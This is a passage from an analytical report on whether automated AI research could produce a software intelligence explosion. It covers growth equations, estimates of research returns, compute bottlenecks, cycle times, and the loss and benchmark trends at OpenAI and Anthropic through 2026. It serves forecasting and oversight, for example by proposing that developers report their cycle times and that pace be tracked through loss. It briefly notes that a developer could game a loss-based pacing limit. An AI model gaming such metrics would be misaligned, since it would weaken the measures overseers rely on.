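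The easy tests are another weakness. A classifier may favour text that resembles exam questions, which would raise scores on OLMES without making a model better at much else. Gundlach has the same worry about HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 on it with fewer than 10 billion tokens of newer text, while the original had probably processed about 100 billion. But OpenAI had repeated a small data set many times, and Gundlach thinks that better text, with the amount held fixed, accounts for only a two- to fourfold gain. That objection applies less to Patel and Han, who trained all their models themselves.

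### The falling price of a fixed ability

Once a model exists, better methods can also make it cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on a test by multiplying the number of tokens they used by the token price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they then looked only at open models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them. After they also allowed for cheaper chips, the remaining gain was about threefold a year.

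The price of running the best models nevertheless rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Scores on the science questions rose only about half as fast when the team held the price of running the test constant.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers Ord's worry about the cost of long reasoning by pointing to the falling price. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later. The article also questions Ord's estimate of the returns to RL, because a newer RL method in Khatri and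 colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of an older one.

Some of the fall in price comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation lowers the price of an existing ability, but it doesn't let a developer reach a new level of ability with the same compute, because somebody has to train the large model first. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

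*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the halving time for compute needs at 6 to 8 months. They are Ho and colleagues' figure for training to a given loss, a guess by Dario Amodei, and the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*, which is for running models. Training and running a model are different costs, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker support than it appears.

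In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates a gain of about 2.5-fold a year for AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips, with a plausible range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. This figure pools one estimate based on running costs with three based on training.

### Methods that need more compute

If a method's advantage grows with scale, progress in methods depends partly on growth in compute and cannot simply replace it. With the exponents measured for LSTMs and transformers, the transformer's advantage grows about 1.9-fold a year if training compute grows fivefold a year, and 1.4-fold if compute grows 2.5-fold. If the largest runs stay the same size, the advantage stops growing. A forecast that applies the past decade's efficiency gains to a world with a fixed stock of chips therefore counts some of the effect of larger runs as the effect of research.

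Finding new methods may require more compute too. An engineer who worked on GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers may also abandon an idea that would have worked at a scale they never tried, and that mistake is harder to notice. Forethought describes each increase in compute as opening a new pool of possible improvements. On that view, methods would improve more slowly if compute stayed at today's level, but a much larger fixed stock of chips might make possible many improvements that nobody had yet explored.

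Better data may depend less on scale. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that much of the past progress in data is the kind automated researchers could make by trying one data set after another and testing the results. Ho also notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need larger runs.

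## Whether research by AI can sustain its own acceleration

Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI software, from testing data sets to inventing new kinds of network, while the number of chips stayed the same. Better methods would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would look for further improvements. If each improvement took less time than the last, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. If each took longer, progress would slow, even if it began fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a feedback loop like this in 2008 without an agreed way to measure it. Economists have since written it as an equation whose constants researchers can try to estimate.

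### From human researchers to AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

Ȧ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, it usually stands for the efficiency of methods, or how much useful work a given amount of computing can do. Ȧ is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two constants describe diminishing returns:

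- λ covers duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β covers the fishing-out of easy discoveries. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29% if the number of researchers stays the same.

A team of people that stays the same size therefore makes smaller percentage gains each year, which is why the chip industry that Bloom and colleagues studied had to keep expanding its research.

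With AI researchers, L no longer stays fixed. If developers devote computing power C to running them, then L = C·A, because more efficient methods fit more researchers onto the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

- Speed of progress: Ȧ = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)
- Percentage growth rate: Ȧ/A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises as methods improve if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

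The table keeps λ at 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| β | r | Growth in researchers needed to keep the pace constant, per doubling | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.78 times | 7% less time | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 times | the same time | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.38 times | 11% more time | 16.7 months |

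Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which more than offsets the rising difficulty in the top row but fails to offset it in the bottom row. As a result, efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 months in the top row and never does in the bottom row. But the first thousandfold gain takes only about twice as long in the bottom row, so if the process soon reaches a limit, Yudkowsky's keyhole is again fairly wide.

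The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is also 1.2, yet each doubling takes 11% less time than the last instead of 7%. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, which would give the first and last rows of the table an r of 1.1 and 0.85. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values of r can't be compared directly.

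The formula L = C·A assumes that AI can already do every part of the research as well as people can, and that developers use efficiency gains only to run more copies. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a kind of lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Tadepalli separately models two effects of better technology, which increases the research each chip can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, extra copies of an AI help less while people still have to do some of the tasks.

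### What the scaling exponent leaves open

A neural scaling law relates loss to effective compute and does not include λ or β. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, doubling either efficiency or training compute lowers the reducible loss by 12%. The law predicts this improvement, but not how much research it takes to double efficiency.

The exponent does matter if developers use better methods to train more capable models instead of running more copies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include this route in a more general condition. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. On fixed hardware and with a fixed number of people, efficiency accelerates if

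a + b·c > 1

- a is the elasticity of research progress with respect to the efficiency already achieved, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation.
- b is the elasticity of a model's capability with respect to efficiency.
- c is the elasticity of research progress with respect to capability.

If efficiency gains only add copies of the same AI, b·c equals λ, and the condition becomes λ > β again. If they go into better models, a small scaling exponent tends to make b small, but a large c can compensate. Suppose a model with 12% less reducible loss did as much research as two copies of its predecessor, for the same running cost. Using the efficiency gain to train that model would then help as much as doubling the workforce. It is hard to forecast how research ability changes as loss falls, and therefore whether such a small improvement in prediction would help research that much.

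### Measuring returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, Jones's equation implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency grew by 40% a year and effort by 20%, r would be about 2.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show how misleading this shortcut can be in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in Elo rating from 2013 to 2024 into savings in computing power, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day to check proposed changes.

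Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. But efficiency grew very unevenly, with a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation, allowing for jumps, they got λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 0.83 would make progress slow down, though the error is large enough that r could be 1.

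For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress. They used the number of paper authors as the input and combined both figures with broad prior assumptions about λ and β.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
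| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates of r are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers excludes values below 1. The estimates also depend on how research input is measured. In a young field, the number of people working at the frontier can grow much faster than the number publishing on the subject in general, and using the faster-growing count would give a lower r. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for productivity in the US economy as a whole, but they could not show with statistical confidence that the usual count of researchers affected productivity.

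Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these results in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave computer vision the most weight because it is closest to frontier AI. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems rose by a median of 28% a year, while the US programming workforce grew by about 7%. That gives an r of about 4, though they advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

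They then considered progress not counted in the efficiency figures. Better fine-tuning and better tools for a trained model multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might as much as double r. New capabilities might double it again. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4. The case for values well above 1 depends on adjustments that nobody has measured directly.

Even an r below 1 could bring a period of very fast progress. If r is 0.7, no effort is duplicated and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this might be close to the current yearly improvement in leading systems, including gains from more and better chips. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall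 towards zero as software nears the physical limits of the hardware, but they see no reason to think those limits lie just above human ability.

### Research on a fixed stock of chips

Past researchers had more computing power every year, so an estimate based only on the number of researchers attributes to them whatever the extra computing contributed. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r to a range of about 0.5 to 2. This range has 1 near its middle, so it gives little support to either side.

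Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the problem explicitly. Research in their model needs both labour and computing power for experiments. The constant σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Below 1, progress eventually depends on the scarcer input. In Jones's notation, efficiency grows explosively on fixed hardware under these conditions:

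| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)·λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the middle condition fails when γ exceeds one-sixth. A modest dependence on experiments would therefore turn the accelerating case in the earlier table into a fading one. Whitfill and Wu consider the bottom condition implausible because, if it held, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion.

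One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is based on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If laboratories buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are good substitutes. Compute did become much cheaper, and the laboratories shifted their spending towards it strongly enough to give an estimate of 2.58.

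But the relevant price may be that of an experiment rather than a calculation. If researchers must test ideas in training runs nearly as large as the leading model's, each experiment gets more expensive as models grow, even while individual calculations get cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this kind instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at about −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without additional experiments.

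The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. They include only 27 yearly observations of the four companies, and the employee counts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, even though they wanted to measure the effect of changing that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which alone could push the second estimate towards zero.

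Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument by pointing out that better methods also let experiments use less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both labour and effective experimental compute doubles research input whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion would then be λ > β even if the two inputs could not replace each other at all. But if useful experiments must match the scale of the most capable model, each one needs more compute as that model grows, and the number the chips can run does not rise.

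A great deal depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which Eth and Davidson cite as an encouraging example. They also expect AI researchers to choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before starting a run, stop it once the result is clear, and work more on prompts and tools that need little training. But with GPT-4.5, many ideas that looked good at small scale failed at a larger one. Predicting the loss of a familiar training recipe is also easier than predicting whether a new one will work.

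### Correcting for methods that improve with scale

Scale-dependent methods can also make an estimate of r too high. Davidson returned to this problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his example, with invented numbers, mixture-of-experts networks improve efficiency 1.1-fold when researchers discover them and fourfold after training compute has grown a thousandfold. On fixed hardware, only the 1.1-fold gain would be available.

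Davidson accepts that this bias weakens the case for an explosion, but he thinks it is small given how AI companies probably measure progress. He guesses that a company asks how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Each method then benefits from only about a year of growth in compute. He illustrates the correction with another invented example:

- The 2025 model uses 10²⁵ operations, and the 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵.
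- With the 2025 methods, matching the 2026 model would take 10²⁶ operations, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold.
- If the company instead trained with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ operations, matching that smaller model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵. The gain on fixed compute is therefore 2.5-fold.

This seemingly minor correction would lower r by about a quarter in this example, enough to turn 1.2 into 0.9, because r depends on growth rates, which are proportional to the logarithms of these gains. The size of the real bias can't be calculated from invented numbers, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to calculate it. His reassurance may not apply to estimates that cover ten or twenty years of progress, because older methods had much longer to benefit from growing compute over those periods.

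Retraining models with the new methods at last year's scale would remove this bias, but would not show how many of those methods researchers could have discovered without larger computers. Eth and Davidson warn that returns could diminish much more steeply once growing compute no longer made new improvements available.

### The time each cycle takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. But a better system can't contribute until it has been designed, trained or modified, and put to work. Ord found that when this delay is included, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time.

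Part of the result holds even without delays. If Ȧ = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level to infinity. If f(A) is A raised to any power above 1, the integral is finite, so A becomes infinite at a finite date. But if f(A) = A·log A, the integral is infinite, and A grows as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Only a narrow class of formulas produces this intermediate kind of growth, and ordinary diminishing returns could easily make growth slower than that.

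Delays make such growth much more likely. Suppose A starts at 2 and each cycle of improvement adds A² to it. A then goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows enormously but is still finite after any finite number of cycles. The continuous version of this rule, Ȧ = A² with time measured in cycles, reaches infinity halfway through the first cycle.

A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the time per cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, must approach zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the cycles last 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, they all fit into two years, and A becomes infinite even if each cycle adds only 1. If they last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and A stays finite at every date, however much each cycle adds.

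Yudkowsky used the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor to show that cycle time affects the speed of growth. In Ord's analysis, cycle time also determines whether an asymptote is possible. He thinks it very unlikely that developers can make cycles arbitrarily short. They can change the software around a model in seconds, but improving its pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest changes affect only a small part of the system, so developers who relied on them alone would probably soon run out of improvements to make.

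Eth and Davidson argue that retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If methods became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. They could also improve some parts of a system without retraining it. Training time can't fall to zero, though, and experiments and checks would take additional time.

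A minimum cycle time would turn an explosion into very fast exponential growth. Suppose each cycle improves AI by the same percentage, the first takes 90 days, and each later one takes 10% less time until cycles reach a minimum of one day. Growth would accelerate for about two and a half years, until AI improved by the same percentage every day that it had in the first 90 days, and then continue at that rate. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate, then become exponential, then level off as AI approaches some limit on intelligence or efficiency.

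These results are weak evidence about whether the early stages would be manageable, since the example that began at 2 had passed three million after four cycles. They do make cycle time worth measuring. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their cycle times, because rising growth rates alone can't show that an asymptote is approaching. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, AI would eventually outpace any exponential, but its level would still be finite at every date.

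Some measures can become infinite while a system's abilities remain limited. For example, the average time before a system makes a mistake becomes infinite if its success rate reaches 100%. Ord applies this to time horizons. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

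In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist who correctly forecast the rapid growth of solar power, expects AI to keep improving much faster than nearly any other technology. But Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam's reasons include that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to prevent a slowdown.

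Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their calibration shows a much smaller gap than the chart does. They calculated that each one-point increase in AI capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, would have to raise productivity in AI research by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimated that the actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

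On these numbers, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong. Against the same threshold, Naam's multiples would mean that each point raises research productivity by only 1.5–3%. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point would more than triple research productivity in a year, while a gain of 15% per point would increase it about sevenfold.

Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but neither is precise enough to show how far below. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation. Engineers' reports of working faster don't reliably show how much faster a company discovers better methods, particularly if experiments take up most of the time. The calculation also lacks good figures for how fast efficiency grows inside AI companies, how they divide their research budgets between people and computing, and what share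 of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures, among others.

Naam also wants better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, who published the essay on the blog Noahpinion, is agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. He also doubts the answer matters much in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

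Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising, so their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's measurements inside Anthropic, published in November 2026, are newer evidence on the same question. Passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would not guarantee that it continued, because the return could fall again if people, experiments or data became a bottleneck. AI could also improve rapidly at the measurable tasks involved in improving AI while improving much more slowly at other economically valuable work.

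## What the measurements of 2024 to 2026 show

None of the main measures of AI progress slowed down between 2024 and 2026, and several sped up. Benchmark scores began to rise faster in 2024, Anthropic's internal scores began to rise faster in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. Whether these changes support the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on their causes. Introducing reasoning models or catching up on a delayed project speeds up progress only once, but a loop in which AI speeds up AI research could keep accelerating it.

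### OpenAI's loss curve

The 13 losses that Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 all come from the same text, a part of OpenAI's codebase that the models had not seen in training. He offered them as a first step towards a measure that developers could share and use to set common limits. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and its newer models have gone below 0.8. GPT-3.5's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, the same average uncertainty as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94 nats comes from different text and a different tokenizer, so these figures don't show how far OpenAI's models are ahead of it.

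OpenAI also links loss levels to abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The objection is strong. OpenAI learned what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do by building it, just as Du and colleagues found their threshold of 2.2 nats by training models on both sides of it. Loss alone also doesn't determine ability, since GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss and very different scores. The mathematics therefore came from a pretrained model at 0.76 combined with the reinforcement learning (RL) and long reasoning available in 2026. OpenAI's forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 names a range in advance, but "transformative"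 is too vague to check.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, analysing the series for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss falls by about 0.022 nats a year on the first line and by 0.156 nats a year, or 7.1 times as fast, on the second, which starts in February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the slower rate and a little over five months at the faster one.

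The factor of seven is less certain than the fall itself. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll. The range is wide partly because the first line averages two very different periods. OpenAI's loss dropped by about 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, at least half the pace of 2026. It then hardly moved until GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The flat period therefore needs explaining as much as the steep fall after it.

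### Why the loss fell

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the default explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary human research. It then made several larger training runs in quick succession, using computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The schedule is feasible, since Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are five or six months apart and outside estimates put the length of a very large training run at three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain that this is what happened.

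The scaling law gives a rough check on whether a backlog could be large enough. The result depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which is unknown, so the table uses three possible values. It applies the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, although that exponent comes from a fit to other text.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at 0.90 nats | Reducible loss at 0.76 nats | Increase in effective compute needed |
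|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 34 times |

Leading developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years, before counting any improvement in methods. Even the bottom row requires less than that. A company that fell behind this trend for two or three years and then caught up could therefore produce a fall of this size without any help from AI researchers. The calculation can't show that OpenAI did so, because the company has not published the training compute of these models.

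The start of the steep fall is harder to explain by AI-assisted research. A better pretraining method lowers the published loss only after someone has developed it, tested it and used it in a full training run. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months longer to show up than improvements to later stages of training. Much of the research behind a model from March 2026 must therefore date from 2025, when AI agents were weaker. The later 2026 models could have benefited more from AI assistance, but a single straight line through all of the year's models can't show whether the early and later ones differ.

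Some of the change in slope may come from the measurement. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more of the text, and a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. This error would hide progress between 2023 and 2024 and make the early line look too flat, but it could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

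OpenAI also admits that the held-out data set is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely. Ivanov's results for open models make Ord's other concern, about testing only on code, look less serious, but they don't show whether OpenAI changed its training mix in 2026.

Data from a second company, Anthropic, help to separate these explanations. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different text, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

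The milder change at Anthropic supports gw's account, because a company without a long delay had less to catch up on. But a delay at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. AI-assisted research, larger training runs or methods that spread between companies could have caused that, and the loss curves don't show which did.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it alone as a limit on progress, since it misses the gains from RL, as Pachocki had acknowledged himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the four problems his post names:

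- It is difficult to compare losses between companies.
- Loss has no direct connection to tests of dangerous abilities that a developer could act on.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor.

Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could manipulate the loss. A model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. OpenAI has no obvious reason to have done anything like this in its published series, but the example shows that loss and ability can be only loosely connected. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, an intelligence explosion would remain possible even if the loss stopped falling.

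### Benchmarks over the same period

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a change of pace in four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

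Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid favoring curves that fit past results but predict poorly, it fitted each curve to the earlier results and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. It then added another result and repeated the fit and the test.

A single straight line fit three of the four measures poorly. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before. WeirdML was the exception, with steady progress along one line. Developers had not aimed their RL at problems like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools, and this may explain why progress there did not speed up. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning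 models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

All three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and RL works well. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. The test also used six-month forecasts over a few years of data, which was too short to establish the shape of the curve. For any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted new results about as well as the two lines did. The difference is central to the argument over an intelligence explosion, because the two lines imply one change of pace followed by steady progress, while some of the other curves imply that the pace will keep rising.

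These indices showed no change comparable to the steep fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll reports that Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR observed in a research note of 5 December that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own Capability Index (MCI) changed slope in early 2026. The researchers had some reason to expect a change, because a better base model should help with most tasks.

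GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. If that ratio held everywhere, a drop from 0.90 to 0.76 nats would raise the score by about 50 points. The leading score on the public index has been rising by 16.6 points a year, according to the Epoch AI trend that Ivanov cites. A single pair of models is a poor basis for estimating the ratio, but the gap between these figures is so wide that a constant ratio looks very unlikely.

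The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A developer can raise benchmark scores by improving this skill while the loss stays flat, as OpenAI did with its first reasoning models. The developer can later improve the base model while this skill advances more slowly. Each kind of progress could then arrive in bursts, while scores on a benchmark with no limit on output would rise fairly evenly. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. If it is right, the factor of seven greatly overstates how much OpenAI's overall progress accelerated in 2026, and the flat curve before it understated the progress of 2024 and 2025.

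### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon measures ability in a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. It originally doubled every seven months. In 2026 METR revised the test, adding longer tasks and removing faulty ones. On the revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon of models released since the start of 2024 has doubled about every four months, which is roughly an eightfold increase a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend.

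The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. METR's calculation assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose in a roughly straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

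As leading models crossed the flat region, their time horizons would grow rapidly without an equally large gain in ability. The leading models of 2026 have time horizons well past 30 minutes, so this effect can't inflate their latest gains, but it makes comparisons with the earlier trend harder.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined another weakness, the measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Some tasks had few attempts, and METR had to estimate the times for others because no person succeeded. Including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

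The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long or too short by the same factor, the curve shifts up or down but keeps its slope. A 2.3-fold error equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. One possible bias could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test for it. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it does.

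By November 2026, measurement itself had become a problem. METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), was titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Timing human workers on longer tasks costs more, and fewer people can complete those tasks. If the best models already solve most of a benchmark's tasks, the benchmark can't show a further acceleration even if one is happening.

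### Inside Anthropic

Public benchmarks also omit models that companies have not released. METR had access to some results from such models for its study of Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

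METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

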